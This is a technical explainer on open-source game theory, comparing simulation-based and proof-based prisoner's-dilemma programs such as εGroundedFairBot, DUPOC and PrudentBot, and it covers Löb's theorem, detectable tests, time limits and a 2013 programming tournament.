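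The same method works for any pair of fixed actions that gives both players more than their minimax payoffs, as long as payoffs are additively separable and ε is small enough. A player who deviates gets at most their minimax payoff plus a gain from the moves the other program makes without simulating, and that gain shrinks with ε.

### Only one action to go on

Cooper and colleagues call policies of this kind *myopic*, because they depend only on the opponent's last action. This rules out some well-known strategies for repeated games, such as *win-stay, lose-shift*. In the prisoner's dilemma, that strategy repeats the player's own last action if the opponent cooperated and switches to the other action if the opponent defected. εGroundedπBot can't use this strategy, because its policy takes only the opponent's last action as input and the strategy also requires the player's own.

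Another is *grim trigger*, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever. Its next action depends on whether the opponent has ever defected, which can't be determined from a single cooperative action.

The program could learn its own previous action by simulating itself as well as its opponent, but each call would then usually start two more. When ε is small, the calls would multiply faster than they ended. Oesterheld tells Filan that the restriction to one action is severe, and wonders how much these programs can do beyond variations on tit for tat.

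The restriction also rules out some of the outcomes in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma example, player 1 cooperates 60% of the time and earns 3.4, while player 2 always cooperates. Suppose player 2 tries to support this outcome with an εGroundedπBot. When the program simulates player 1, the result is a defection 40% of the time, even if player 1 is keeping to the agreement. Player 2 is supposed to always cooperate, so the program has to cooperate whether the simulation returns a cooperation or a defection. It therefore cooperates with every opponent, and player 1 can earn 4 by always defecting.

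In fact, no equilibrium in which player 2 uses an εGroundedπBot gives player 1 more than 3 in this game:

1. If player 1 always cooperates, player 1 earns at most 3, because the only income is 3 whenever player 2 cooperates.
2. Payoffs are additively separable, so a program that sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects earns an average of what the two constant actions earn.
3. If player 1 earns more than 3 in equilibrium, always defecting must therefore be strictly better than always cooperating, and player 1 must always defect.
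4. Player 2 then earns 1 by always defecting and less by ever cooperating, so player 2 must always defect too.
5. Player 1 then earns only 1, which contradicts the assumption that player 1 earns more than 3.

The folk theorem, by contrast, allows player 1 to earn as much as 3.67.

Less extreme inequality is possible if both programs randomise. Again let ε = 0.1, and suppose player 2's program always cooperates when opening or after a cooperation, and cooperates about 63% of the time after a defection. Player 1 then earns 3 whether cooperating or defecting. Suppose player 1's program cooperates one third of the time when opening or after a defection, and about 70% of the time after a cooperation. Player 2 then earns 2 either way. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the programs are in equilibrium with payoffs of 3 and 2. But neither would lose by changing programs either, so neither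 has an incentive to keep the particular mixture of actions that produces those payoffs.

Cooper and colleagues find the same problem in a trust game where one player is supposed to randomise. A myopic policy can't punish that player for choosing the greedy action too often without also punishing them when the choice was agreed. A program with access to a longer history can do better, because the players could replace the randomness with a fixed pattern, such as cooperating in three of every five rounds, and the program could then tell scheduled defections from unscheduled ones.

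## Differently written opponents and proof-based opponents

Cooper and colleagues describe simulation-based programs as relatively robust because they respond the same way to any two programs that behave the same. In the prisoner's dilemma, εGroundedFairBot's probability of cooperating depends only on ε and on the probability that the opponent cooperates when given εGroundedFairBot's code. It therefore treats two opponents the same if that probability is the same for both, however their code is written.

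### Small changes to a copy

Suppose two players agree on a program, but player 2 adds a space, swaps the branches, or changes a number the program uses. The table shows what happens with CliqueBot, εGroundedFairBot and the proof-based program DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation").

| Player 2's change | CliqueBot | DUPOC | εGroundedFairBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a space | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
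| Swaps the branches | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Picks a different number | (Has no such number) | Both cooperate if both length limits are large enough | Both cooperate if at least one ε is above 0 |

Swapping the branches of εGroundedFairBot produces a program that runs the opponent with probability 1 − ε and otherwise cooperates. Running this program gives the same distribution of actions as running the original, so the swap changes nothing for either player.

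Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives further examples of differences that defeat CliqueBot, such as an added comment or one player writing in C++ and the other in Python. εGroundedFairBot can handle a program in another language as long as it can run that program.

CliqueBot could be given a list of acceptable texts instead of just one. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and find it still brittle, because someone has to decide in advance which programs belong on the list. They would prefer a program that can determine whether an opponent is worth cooperating with.

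The idea that a program should treat opponents alike if they act the same is hard to turn into a general definition. Filan points out that CliqueBot and its swapped version don't act the same, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. A rule that applies only to programs that always act alike would therefore allow CliqueBot to treat the two differently.

Oesterheld concedes that robustness is only an intuition. He tells Filan that a game theorist at a conference found it strange that no *solution concept* (a formal criterion, like Nash equilibrium, for which outcomes count as stable) captured it. Part of the difficulty is deciding which changes should count as harmless. An extra space clearly should, but it is less clear how a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates only 95% of the time.

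### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

DUPOC searches for a formal proof about its opponent:

```
DUPOC(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent(my code) = cooperate: cooperate
    otherwise: defect
```

Barasz and colleagues call this program FairBot, and the name DUPOC comes from later work by Critch. The proofs are usually in *Peano arithmetic*, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode a program's text and every step of its computation, so "this program cooperates with that one" can be expressed as a statement of arithmetic. The programs can therefore be written in different languages.

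DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot because it is easy to prove that CooperateBot cooperates. It finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects against DefectBot. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, DUPOC never cooperates with a program that defects against it. εGroundedFairBot cooperates with such a program with probability ε.

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other, though this is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like the endless regress of two copying programs. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) report in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* that when they asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what the programs would do, about 95% guessed that they would defect.

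### Löb's theorem

The reason is *Löb's theorem*, a result in logic. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can prove P.

A consistent system of this kind can't prove "if S is provable, then S" for every statement S, even though its proofs are supposed to establish truths. When S is the false statement 0 = 1, the claim amounts to saying that 0 = 1 is not provable, and so that the system is free of contradictions. Gödel showed that such a system can't prove its own consistency.

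Suppose each player writes a version of DUPOC separately. Let $A$ be the statement that player 1's program cooperates and $B$ the statement that player 2's does. If $A$ is provable, player 2's program finds the proof and cooperates, so $B$ is true. Likewise, if $B$ is provable, $A$ is true. A proof of "$A$ and $B$" would provide proofs of both, so if "$A$ and $B$" is provable, it is true. The proof system can prove this implication from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove "$A$ and $B$", so each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

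Critch and colleagues outline why the theorem holds in this case. Let Ψ be the sentence "if Ψ is provable, then both programs cooperate". A sentence can refer to itself in this way for much the same reason that a quine can reproduce its own text. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that Ψ is provable.
2. Combining Ψ with the fact that Ψ is provable, the system can prove that both programs cooperate.
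3. The programs find this proof and cooperate.
4. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. This is Ψ itself, which means that steps 1 to 3 amount to a proof of Ψ.
5. Since Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate.

This argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good for the players, so it also holds with the two actions swapped. CUPOD, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it can prove that its opponent defects and otherwise cooperates. By the swapped argument, two copies of CUPOD defect, just as two copies of εGroundedFairBot would if their blind action were "defect".

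In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of how DUPOC and CUPOD play against each other, for a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and every proof into another proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it defects and CUPOD cooperates.

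εGroundedFairBot and CUPOD both cooperate. εGroundedFairBot always has some chance of cooperating blindly, so there is no proof that it defects for certain. CUPOD therefore cooperates, and εGroundedFairBot copies it. This pair is not an equilibrium, because a player facing CUPOD could earn 4 by submitting DUPOC.

### Limits on proof length

No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement is provable, so a practical DUPOC has to stop searching for a proof at some point. Critch limits each proof to $k$ characters. If $k$ is 10, DUPOC defects even against CooperateBot, because no proof that CooperateBot cooperates is that short.

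Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. It follows that two such programs cooperate if both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. The result also covers other programs that cooperate whenever they find a proof of the opponent's cooperation, provided they allow longer proofs for opponents with longer code.

### CIMCIC and PrudentBot

Critch and colleagues also propose CIMCIC, which stands for "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation from the opponent". It searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. The proof is trivial against an exact copy, because both halves of the statement describe the same program with the same input. Two differently written versions also cooperate with each other, by Löb's theorem. CIMCIC never cooperates with a program that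 defects against it, because it would then have proved a false statement.

Barasz and colleagues designed *PrudentBot* to cooperate with DUPOC but defect against CooperateBot. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates with it and another that the opponent defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second requirement.

To show that DUPOC defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to rule out that DUPOC finds a proof of the false statement that DefectBot cooperates. Such a proof would exist if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, because an inconsistent system proves every statement. PrudentBot therefore looks for its own proof in a slightly stronger system, which adds the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

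Oesterheld relaxes PrudentBot's requirement so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The original PrudentBot in effect uses θ = 1, which εGroundedFairBot cannot satisfy because it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Setting θ = 0 removes the requirement and turns PrudentBot into DUPOC.

### Mixing the two approaches

In a 2022 note, Oesterheld shows that players can cooperate even if they choose different programs from among DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot. Any two of these programs cooperate and are in equilibrium if 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and θ ≤ 1 − ε. CliqueBot is not compatible with any of them.

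CIMCIC and εGroundedFairBot are the simplest pair. CIMCIC has to prove that if it cooperates, εGroundedFairBot does too. There are only two cases:

- If εGroundedFairBot acts blindly, it cooperates.
- If it runs CIMCIC, it copies CIMCIC's action, which is "cooperate" by assumption.

This completes the proof, so CIMCIC cooperates, and εGroundedFairBot then cooperates in both cases. The argument doesn't need Löb's theorem.

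DUPOC has to prove that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, without assuming anything about its own action:

1. If it is provable that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates, εGroundedFairBot cooperates, whether it acts blindly or copies.
3. So if it is provable that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, it does cooperate.
4. The system can prove step 3 from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that εGroundedFairBot cooperates.
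5. DUPOC finds this proof and cooperates, and so does εGroundedFairBot.

These proofs need very little probability theory, although they are about a program that randomises. In the model with strings of random bits, a proof only has to distinguish strings that make εGroundedFairBot act blindly from strings that don't.

Against PrudentBot, the result depends on θ. εGroundedFairBot defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε, so it meets the additional requirement if θ ≤ 1 − ε. PrudentBot then needs only the proof that DUPOC needs, and both programs cooperate. With three random bits, for example, ε is 1/8. Seven of the eight possible openings lead to defection against DefectBot, so PrudentBot can prove that the probability of defection is 7/8.

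Suppose instead that ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95. εGroundedFairBot defects against DefectBot only 90% of the time, so PrudentBot defects. PrudentBot then earns 1.3 on average and εGroundedFairBot earns 0.9, the same as when DefectBot plays εGroundedFairBot, although both could have earned 3. PrudentBot's designer could avoid this by lowering θ to 0.9. The other designer could instead lower ε to 0.05, but two copies of εGroundedFairBot would then need an average of 19 simulated calls per run instead of 9.

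As worded, one proposition in Oesterheld's note treats θ = 1 − ε as a failure, but the proof and the final theorem treat it as a success. Success is correct because PrudentBot requires a probability of *at least* θ.

A player can earn more than 3 only by sometimes defecting while the other player cooperates. The three proof-based programs never cooperate when the other player defects. εGroundedFairBot sometimes does, but for ε up to 2/3 the gain is too small to make defecting worthwhile. The compatible pairs are therefore equilibria.

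Two players who choose from these four programs therefore don't have to agree on a text, or even on a method. However, the theorem puts no limit on proof length. Critch has shown that DUPOC works with such a limit, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues still listed the existence of a version of PrudentBot with limited computing power as an open problem.

### Running an opponent or proving things about it

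The main practical argument for simulation is that it works even on a large neural network that nobody understands. Cooper and colleagues note that proving anything about such a network's output may be difficult or impossible. Even if the network always cooperated with DUPOC, DUPOC would defect unless it could find a proof that the network cooperates.

DUPOC can therefore treat two programs differently even though they act the same, if only one has a short enough proof that it cooperates. Critch and colleagues see this as an advantage because it rewards programs whose cooperation is easy to verify, which gives designers a reason to write clear code.

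The two approaches also differ in how they treat an opponent that cooperates most of the time. εGroundedFairBot sees a single sampled action, while DUPOC requires certainty. The table shows average payoffs with ε = 0.1:

| Opponent | εGroundedFairBot earns | Opponent earns | DUPOC earns | Opponent earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates 99% of the time | 2.98 | 2.98 | 3.97 | 0.01 |
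| Always cooperates, but the proof is too long | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

DUPOC earns more in every row, but in the last two rows it does so by defecting against programs that nearly always or always cooperate with it. Those programs' designers would have good reason to replace them, and if they switched to DefectBot, DUPOC would earn only 1.

Critch and colleagues describe a less strict version of DUPOC that cooperates with probability $q$ if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least $q$. Two copies with independent random numbers both cooperate with probability at least $q^2$, which is about 98% for $q = 0.99$.

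Running time is harder to compare. DUPOC avoids the long chains of calls that two copies of εGroundedFairBot make when ε is small, but a naive proof search can take far longer. If DUPOC tries all strings in alphabetical order, its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. With 50 symbols, there are about $10^{170}$ strings of 100 characters.

Critch and colleagues reply that the designer can choose the search order. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. They argue that verification can then be faster than mutual simulation. This works best if the designers anticipate how the other program will be written, and Critch and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between speed and flexibility. In 2022 they left building a DUPOC that cooperates with a copy of itself on an ordinary computer as an open problem, though they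 expected this to be possible.

When εGroundedFairBot plays against DUPOC, its running time hardly depends on ε. DUPOC analyses its opponent without running it, so εGroundedFairBot simulates DUPOC at most once. DUPOC's search for a proof takes up most of the running time.

Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a successful simulation is itself a computational proof of what the simulated program does. The record of a completed run shows, step by step, why a deterministic program produced its action. If the program randomises, the record proves only what it does with the random numbers used in that run. This is why a single simulation isn't enough for εGroundedFairBot to distinguish an opponent that always cooperates from one that cooperates 99% of the time.

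Duclaux and colleagues concentrate on proof-based programs because a simulation that never finishes proves nothing. Grounding removes this problem when two copies of εGroundedFairBot play each other. The compiler that Oesterheld suggested for shortening their runs in effect relies on a simple proof.

Proof searches can also end without an answer. Duclaux and colleagues point out that failing to prove a statement does not prove its opposite. When DUPOC defects, it may have missed a proof that exists.

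Oesterheld likes the proof-based approach but asks Filan how many real programs one could prove things about. Filan treats proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about another agent, and hopes that something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs too. Filan also likes the idea of combining the approaches in a program that cooperates if there is a proof that this leads to a good outcome and otherwise falls back on simulation. Such a program could cooperate quickly with opponents it can prove things about and still cooperate with those it can only run.

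## Unconditional cooperators, detectable tests and time limits

Two copies of εGroundedFairBot are in equilibrium, but this guarantees a good result only against a copy. Against other programs, εGroundedFairBot sometimes earns less than it could. The simplest example is CooperateBot, with which it always cooperates and earns 3, although defecting would earn 4.

Filan finds this "pretty sad". Most things a program meets in the world, such as a water bottle, are not players, and there is no reason to make sacrifices for them. Oesterheld's example is a rock with the word "cooperate" on it. Filan adds that people who enter contests for such programs often write careless ones, which a good program should exploit.

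Proof-based programs can have the same fault. DUPOC cooperates with CooperateBot. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) describes a newer program that also does so. This program searches simultaneously for proofs that it should cooperate and proofs that it should defect, and acts on the first one it finds.

An easy patch is to start εGroundedFairBot with a line that defects if the opponent never reads the other player's code. Oesterheld recommends such checks for winning contests but considers them a hack. A CooperateBot that runs its opponent and ignores the result would pass this check.

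### Why exploiting CooperateBot can be a mistake

Oesterheld also argues that a strategic opponent might submit CooperateBot on purpose. Suppose player 2 picks a program at random from an endless list:

- Level 0 is CooperateBot.
- Level 1 runs its opponent with Level 0's code as input and copies the result.
- Level 2 runs its opponent with Level 1's code as input and copies the result, and so on.

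If player 2 picks Level 0, player 1's program can defect and earn 4. But player 1 has to choose a program before knowing the level, and Level 1 defects against any program that defects against Level 0.

To see when exploitation pays, suppose player 2 picks Level $k$ with probability $p_k = ε(1-ε)^k$, and player 1's program cooperates with Level $k$ with probability $c_k$. Level 0 always cooperates, and each Level $k+1$ cooperates with probability $c_k$. With the original payoffs, player 1 earns

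$$1 + 3ε + \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (3p_{k+1} - p_k)\,c_k.$$

Cooperating with Level $k$ lowers player 1's payoff by 1 if player 2 picked that level, and raises it by 3 if player 2 picked the next one. Player 1 therefore does best by cooperating with every level as long as $3(1-ε) \ge 1$, which gives the familiar limit of ε ≤ 2/3. With ε = 0.1, a program that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 in 10% of games and loses 3 in 9% of them, for an average loss of 0.17.

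Both players can use such a list. If Level 3 plays Level 5, each simulation lowers one of the two levels by one, until a call reaches CooperateBot. Any two levels therefore cooperate, and every run ends. The programs can be deterministic because the players randomise when they choose them.

The argument depends on how likely player 1 is to meet such an opponent. Suppose a share $q$ of opponents submit CooperateBot, and the rest pick from the list with ε = 0.1. On average, defecting against CooperateBot then gains $q + 0.1(1-q)$ and loses $0.27(1-q)$, so it is worthwhile once $q$ exceeds about 15%.

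Oesterheld expects plain CooperateBots to be much more common in contests than such lists, and guesses that perhaps 30% of contest entries do nothing useful, so exploiting CooperateBots makes sense there. If the opponent's author had published work on program equilibrium, Oesterheld would be more cautious. Filan worries that programs would then have to judge whether someone designed their opponent strategically. Different authors might write this check differently, and some would get it wrong. The added complexity would also make it harder for proof-based opponents to prove anything about the program.

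### Adding a second simulation

Tit for tat also cooperates with an unconditional cooperator. In a long repeated game, however, a player can defect once and see whether the other player reacts. A program chooses only one action, so it would have to find out in advance how its opponent would respond to defection.

Filan sees no clear way to do this by simulation. Running the opponent against a different program only shows how the opponent treats that program. DefectBot is the obvious stand-in, and PrudentBot uses it in its proof-based test. A simulation-based version might look like this:

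```
with probability ε: cooperate
run opponent with DefectBot's code as input
if it cooperates: defect
otherwise: run opponent with my code as input
           and do whatever it does
```

A program that runs a second simulation may never halt. If the stand-in also ran its opponent, the calls would multiply, as they would if εGroundedπBot simulated itself as well as its opponent. DefectBot avoids this because it defects without running any other program.

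But the test creates a new problem when two copies of this program meet. Each call cooperates blindly with probability ε, which ends the chain with a cooperation. If it doesn't, the simulated copy cooperates blindly with DefectBot with probability ε, which ends the chain with a defection. The two endings are almost equally likely, so each copy cooperates with probability

$$\frac{ε}{ε + (1-ε)ε} = \frac{1}{2-ε}.$$

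That is 53% at ε = 0.1, and a smaller ε brings it closer to 50%.

Repeating the test makes copies cooperate more often. HonoreDB, who entered a 2013 contest on the forum LessWrong, explains such a program in a comment on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. The program ran its opponent twice against a disguised DefectBot, defected if the opponent cooperated both times, and otherwise copied the opponent. When εGroundedFairBot is given two tests in this way, its copies cooperate 92% of the time at ε = 0.1, and this rises to 99% with three tests.

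Even so, the copies are not quite in equilibrium. With two tests, a copy earns 2.83, while an opponent that always cooperates with this program but never with DefectBot earns 3.

### Tests that the opponent can recognise

An opponent can also detect that it is playing DefectBot and change its behavior. Adding the line "if the opponent is DefectBot, defect" to CooperateBot lets it pass PrudentBot's test. PrudentBot then cooperates with the modified program, although defecting would earn PrudentBot 4.

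*A failed solution to open-source game theory* runs into the same difficulty from another direction. Its aim is to replace long chains of simulations with a test of whether the opponent is *nice*, meaning that it won't exploit an opponent it believes will cooperate. The first attempt is a program that runs the opponent against CooperateBot:

```
NiceProbeSimulator(opponent):
    if opponent(CooperateBot) = cooperate: cooperate
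    otherwise: defect
```

This is Level 1 of Oesterheld's list. εGroundedFairBot passes the test after at most two nested calls, because it either cooperates blindly or copies CooperateBot. But the post also gives a program that defeats the test:

```
AntiNiceProbeSimulator(opponent):
    run opponent with an empty input
    if it returns an action: do the same
    if it crashes: defect
```

The match between the two goes as follows:

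1. NiceProbeSimulator runs AntiNiceProbeSimulator against CooperateBot.
2. CooperateBot ignores its input, so it cooperates even when the input is empty. AntiNiceProbeSimulator does the same and passes the test.
3. NiceProbeSimulator therefore cooperates in the real game.
4. In the real game, AntiNiceProbeSimulator runs NiceProbeSimulator with an empty input. NiceProbeSimulator crashes because it tries to use the input as a program.
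5. AntiNiceProbeSimulator defects and earns 4, while NiceProbeSimulator gets 0.

Blocking this particular trick would not help, because an opponent can always distinguish a stand-in that ignores its input from the program it faces in the real game. εGroundedFairBot avoids the problem by giving the simulated opponent εGroundedFairBot's own code, which the opponent also receives in the real game.

The programs on Oesterheld's list don't depend on hiding the test either. With ε = 0.1, AntiNiceProbeSimulator earns 3 against Level 0 and 4 against Level 1. Level 2 tests it against Level 1, where it defects, and the higher levels detect it in the same way. It earns 1 against Level 2 and every higher level, for an overall average of 1.47.

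### Editing the opponent's code

A program could instead change the opponent's code and examine the result. Similarly, Oesterheld tells Filan that if programs could run each other but not read each other's code, one could ask what an opponent would do if every call to the other player returned a fixed action.

The second attempt in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, NiceProbeInspector, replaces every call the opponent makes to the other player's program with the answer "cooperate". It then checks whether the edited code can still defect, and cooperates if it can't. εGroundedFairBot passes because, after the edit, it cooperates whether or not it reaches a replaced call. The check still requires a proof, but a much easier one than DUPOC needs, because the edited program no longer depends on NiceProbeInspector.

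Another trick works against this version. The opponent cooperates if NiceProbeInspector cooperates with DefectBot, and defects otherwise. The edit replaces the simulation with "cooperate", so the opponent seems unable to defect. In the real game, NiceProbeInspector defects against DefectBot, so the opponent defects and earns 4.

The post's remedy is to replace only those calls in which the opponent runs NiceProbeInspector on the opponent's own code. The rules of the game would also have to restrict how programs can refer to each other. Otherwise, a program could store its opponent under another name, and the replacement would miss calls that use that name.

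Even with these restrictions, two copies of NiceProbeInspector defect against each other. Each copy inspects the other without running it, so the edit has nothing to replace. The analysis then can't determine what the code does, so both defect.

NiceProbeInspector could treat inspections like simulations and replace their results with "cooperate" too. But an opponent could inspect a copy of NiceProbeInspector rewritten to always defect, and cooperate only if the result was "cooperate". Replacing that result would make this opponent look nice, although it always defects in the real game.

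A commenter on the post compares niceness to fairness in *inside the mind of a fair player cooperating*. There, betraying a player means defecting even though there is a proof that the player cooperates. A fair player cooperates if there is a proof that the opponent won't betray it. Fair players never betray anyone, so two players cooperate if each can prove that the other is fair. This avoids the failure against a copy, but it again requires proofs about programs that reason about each other.

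### Time limits

The post's other unsolved problem is a program that intends to cooperate but runs out of time:

```
BudgetBot(opponent):
    run opponent with my code as input for up to one second
    if it finishes: do whatever it does
    otherwise: defect
```

NiceProbeInspector correctly classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates with it. The edit removes BudgetBot's simulation, so the edited program never runs out of time. In the real game, BudgetBot has to simulate NiceProbeInspector's whole analysis, and if that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects.

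BudgetBot can also run out of time against εGroundedFairBot. Suppose one second is enough for a chain that contains $m$ calls of εGroundedFairBot. BudgetBot never acts without simulating its opponent, so it runs out of time with probability $(1-ε)^m$. If $m$ is 10, this happens 35% of the time with ε = 0.1 and 90% of the time with ε = 0.01. To keep the probability below 1%, BudgetBot needs enough time for 44 calls at ε = 0.1 and 459 at ε = 0.01. A very small ε does no harm when payoffs don't depend on computing time, but it can prevent cooperation with an opponent that has a time limit.

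Two BudgetBots always defect against each other, because each runs the other until time runs out. If BudgetBot were changed to cooperate when time runs out, an opponent could earn 4 by waiting more than a second and then defecting.

Another commenter on the post suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of computing steps, which the commenter calls "gas". A program that runs its opponent has to give the simulation part of its own allowance, and the simulation can pass on part of what it receives. Suppose a program starts with 100 steps, and each call uses 10 and passes on the rest. The tenth call has only 10 steps left, so it has to act without simulating. If it cooperates and each earlier call copies the action of the program it simulates, both players cooperate. The allowance replaces ε and ensures that every run ends, without any randomness.

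However, if programs can read how many steps they have left, they can detect whether they are in a simulation, because only the program in the real game has all 100 steps. A program that defects when it has 100 steps and cooperates when it has fewer would look cooperative in every simulation and earn 4 against a copying program. The same problem arises in a repeated game with a known last round. The organisers could solve it by hiding the step allowance from the programs or drawing its size at random.

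### Tournaments

All of these problems appeared in the LessWrong contest. Alex Mennen announced it in June 2013, according to LessWrong's *Open Source Game Theory*, and MimicBot, the forerunner of εGroundedFairBot, came out of the discussion. The 21 entries were programs in Scheme, a dialect of the programming language Lisp, and could read and run each other. Each played every other entry once. A commenter later ran the whole contest another 100 times and averaged the scores, which *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results* gives alongside the originals:

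| Entry | What it did | Original score | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Sy | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 34.95 |
| rpglover64 | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.03 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.48 |
| selbram | Ran its opponent, but in practice always defected | 34 | 36.15 |
| BloodyShrimp | Ran its opponent and checked for altered copies | 34 | 34.37 |
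| Quinn | Cooperated with CooperateBot, otherwise waited and defected | 33 | 37.08 |
| Three CooperateBots | Always cooperated | 24, 26 and 28 | About 26.1 each |

The top three entries in the original contest ignored their opponents' code, but their high placement was partly luck. The three CooperateBots behaved identically but still finished up to 4 points apart. Over 100 runs, the three random entries came third, sixth and seventh.

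Quinn's entry, which came first in the repeated runs, would defeat NiceProbeSimulator. It cooperated only with CooperateBot, so it looked cooperative to any program that tested it against CooperateBot, as Quinn intended. BloodyShrimp's program could recognise some simulations, because it defected if its opponent's code changed length from one call to the next. εGroundedFairBot would not trigger this defection, because it always passes on its exact code.

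Quinn's entry also exploited the time limit by waiting nine seconds before it defected. A program that ran it twice would exceed the limit and score 0 instead of the 1 it would have earned from mutual defection. HonoreDB's entry, with its two tests against DefectBot, ran out of time in this way. Several other entries, like BudgetBot, defected if a simulation took too long. Quinn thought some opponents might delete the waiting instruction before running the entry, so the entry also checked whether the time had passed.

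Not all the CooperateBots were careless entries. One entrant had run a trial contest with strategies from the forum discussion, and CooperateBot did well because many of the strategies tested whether their opponent cooperated with CooperateBot. Another entrant planned to exploit CooperateBots but, broadly in line with Oesterheld's argument, dropped the idea for fear of programs that punish this. That entrant regretted the decision after learning that the contest had three CooperateBots.

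The results are weak evidence about which programs are in equilibrium. selbram's entry always defected and did well because many other programs cooperated with it. Most of those programs would have cooperated with DefectBot too, and the people who wrote them would presumably fix this before a second contest. One commenter also expected random programs to do badly in a rematch, since they are easy to detect and defect against.

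Filan later entered a contest for short JavaScript programs on the prediction market site Manifold. The organisers disqualified programs that ran for too long, and many entrants used simple text checks, for example cooperating with any program that contained a particular phrase. Filan thinks such checks are better than nothing when a program can't do much computation. People could submit up to three programs and bet on the winner. Filan realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit two programs that cooperated only with one chosen program, and then bet on that program.

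In more recent experiments, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the programs (*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*). One program, for a game about collecting coins on a grid, simulated its opponent's next move before choosing its own. It ran a built-in version of the rule its opponent had used in the previous round instead of the opponent's current code, so it would have predicted wrongly if the opponent had changed its rule.

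## Why simulating two opponents breaks the method

The programs so far have had a single opponent. With three players, a program may need to react to two. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma where each player who cooperates gives 1 to every player, including themselves, and each player who defects keeps 2. A player's payoff depends on how many of the others cooperate:

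| | Both others cooperate | One other cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Player defects** | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Defecting always earns a player 1 more than cooperating, so without programs all three players defect and get 2 each. They would get 3 each if they all cooperated.

The obvious way to extend εGroundedFairBot to this game is to run both opponents:

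```
with probability ε: cooperate
otherwise: run both opponents, each with the other
           two players' code as input,
           and cooperate if both of them do
```

### How the calls multiply

Suppose all three players submit this program with ε = 0.1. Each call has a 90% chance of starting two more, so it starts 1.8 on average. Those calls start 3.24 between them, and the tenth level of simulation contains about 357 calls on average. Cooper and colleagues call this "a hydra of simulations".

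A call that starts two simulations ends only if both of them end. Let $f$ be the probability that a call ends. It either cooperates blindly or has to wait for two calls that each end with the same probability $f$, so

$$f = ε + (1-ε)f^2.$$

This equation has two solutions, $f = 1$ and $f = ε/(1-ε)$. To see which one is correct, let $f_t$ be the probability that a run ends without going more than $t$ levels deep. Then $f_0 = ε$, and each further level gives

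$$f_t = ε + (1-ε)f_{t-1}^2.$$

At ε = 0.1, the first four values are 10%, 10.9%, 11.07% and 11.10%. They keep rising but never pass $ε/(1-ε)$, because if $f_{t-1}$ is at most that value, then $f_t$ is at most

$$ε + (1-ε)\left(\frac{ε}{1-ε}\right)^2 = \frac{ε}{1-ε}.$$

For ε below 1/2, this limit is less than 1, so it is the probability that a run ends. At ε = 0.1 it is 1/9, about 11%. Of the runs that end, nine in ten do so because the first call cooperates without simulating anyone. The game requires an action from each of the three players, so all three runs must end, which happens in only one game in 729.

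In the two-player game, a smaller ε only made the program slower, but here it makes a run less likely to end. With ε = 0.01, the chance of ending is about 1%. Skipping the second simulation whenever the first returns "defect" would not help, because when copies of this program play each other, every call that ends returns "cooperate".

Programs that may never halt have no defined payoffs, so three copies with ε below 1/2 can't be an equilibrium. With ε at 1/2 or above, they do halt, but Filan objects that such a program isn't simulating much. In this game, a player who always defects also earns 2 plus 1 for each opponent that cooperates blindly, or $2 + 2ε$ on average, which is too much to deter defection if it exceeds 3, as it does when ε is above 1/2. Only an ε of exactly 1/2 both makes the programs halt and deters defection, and the average run is then infinitely long.

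### At most one simulation on average

Whether the calls die out depends on the average number of simulations that each call starts directly. The calls form a *branching process*, which Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied in the 1870s to find out how surnames become extinct. If each man has more than one son on average, his surname has some chance of surviving forever. Cooper and colleagues prove that, similarly, if each call directly starts more than one simulation on average, the programs have a positive chance of never halting.

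A program can still run both opponents occasionally. Suppose that with ε = 0.1 it usually runs one opponent, but runs both in a certain share of calls:

| Calls that run both opponents | Average simulations started per call | Runs that end | Average calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|
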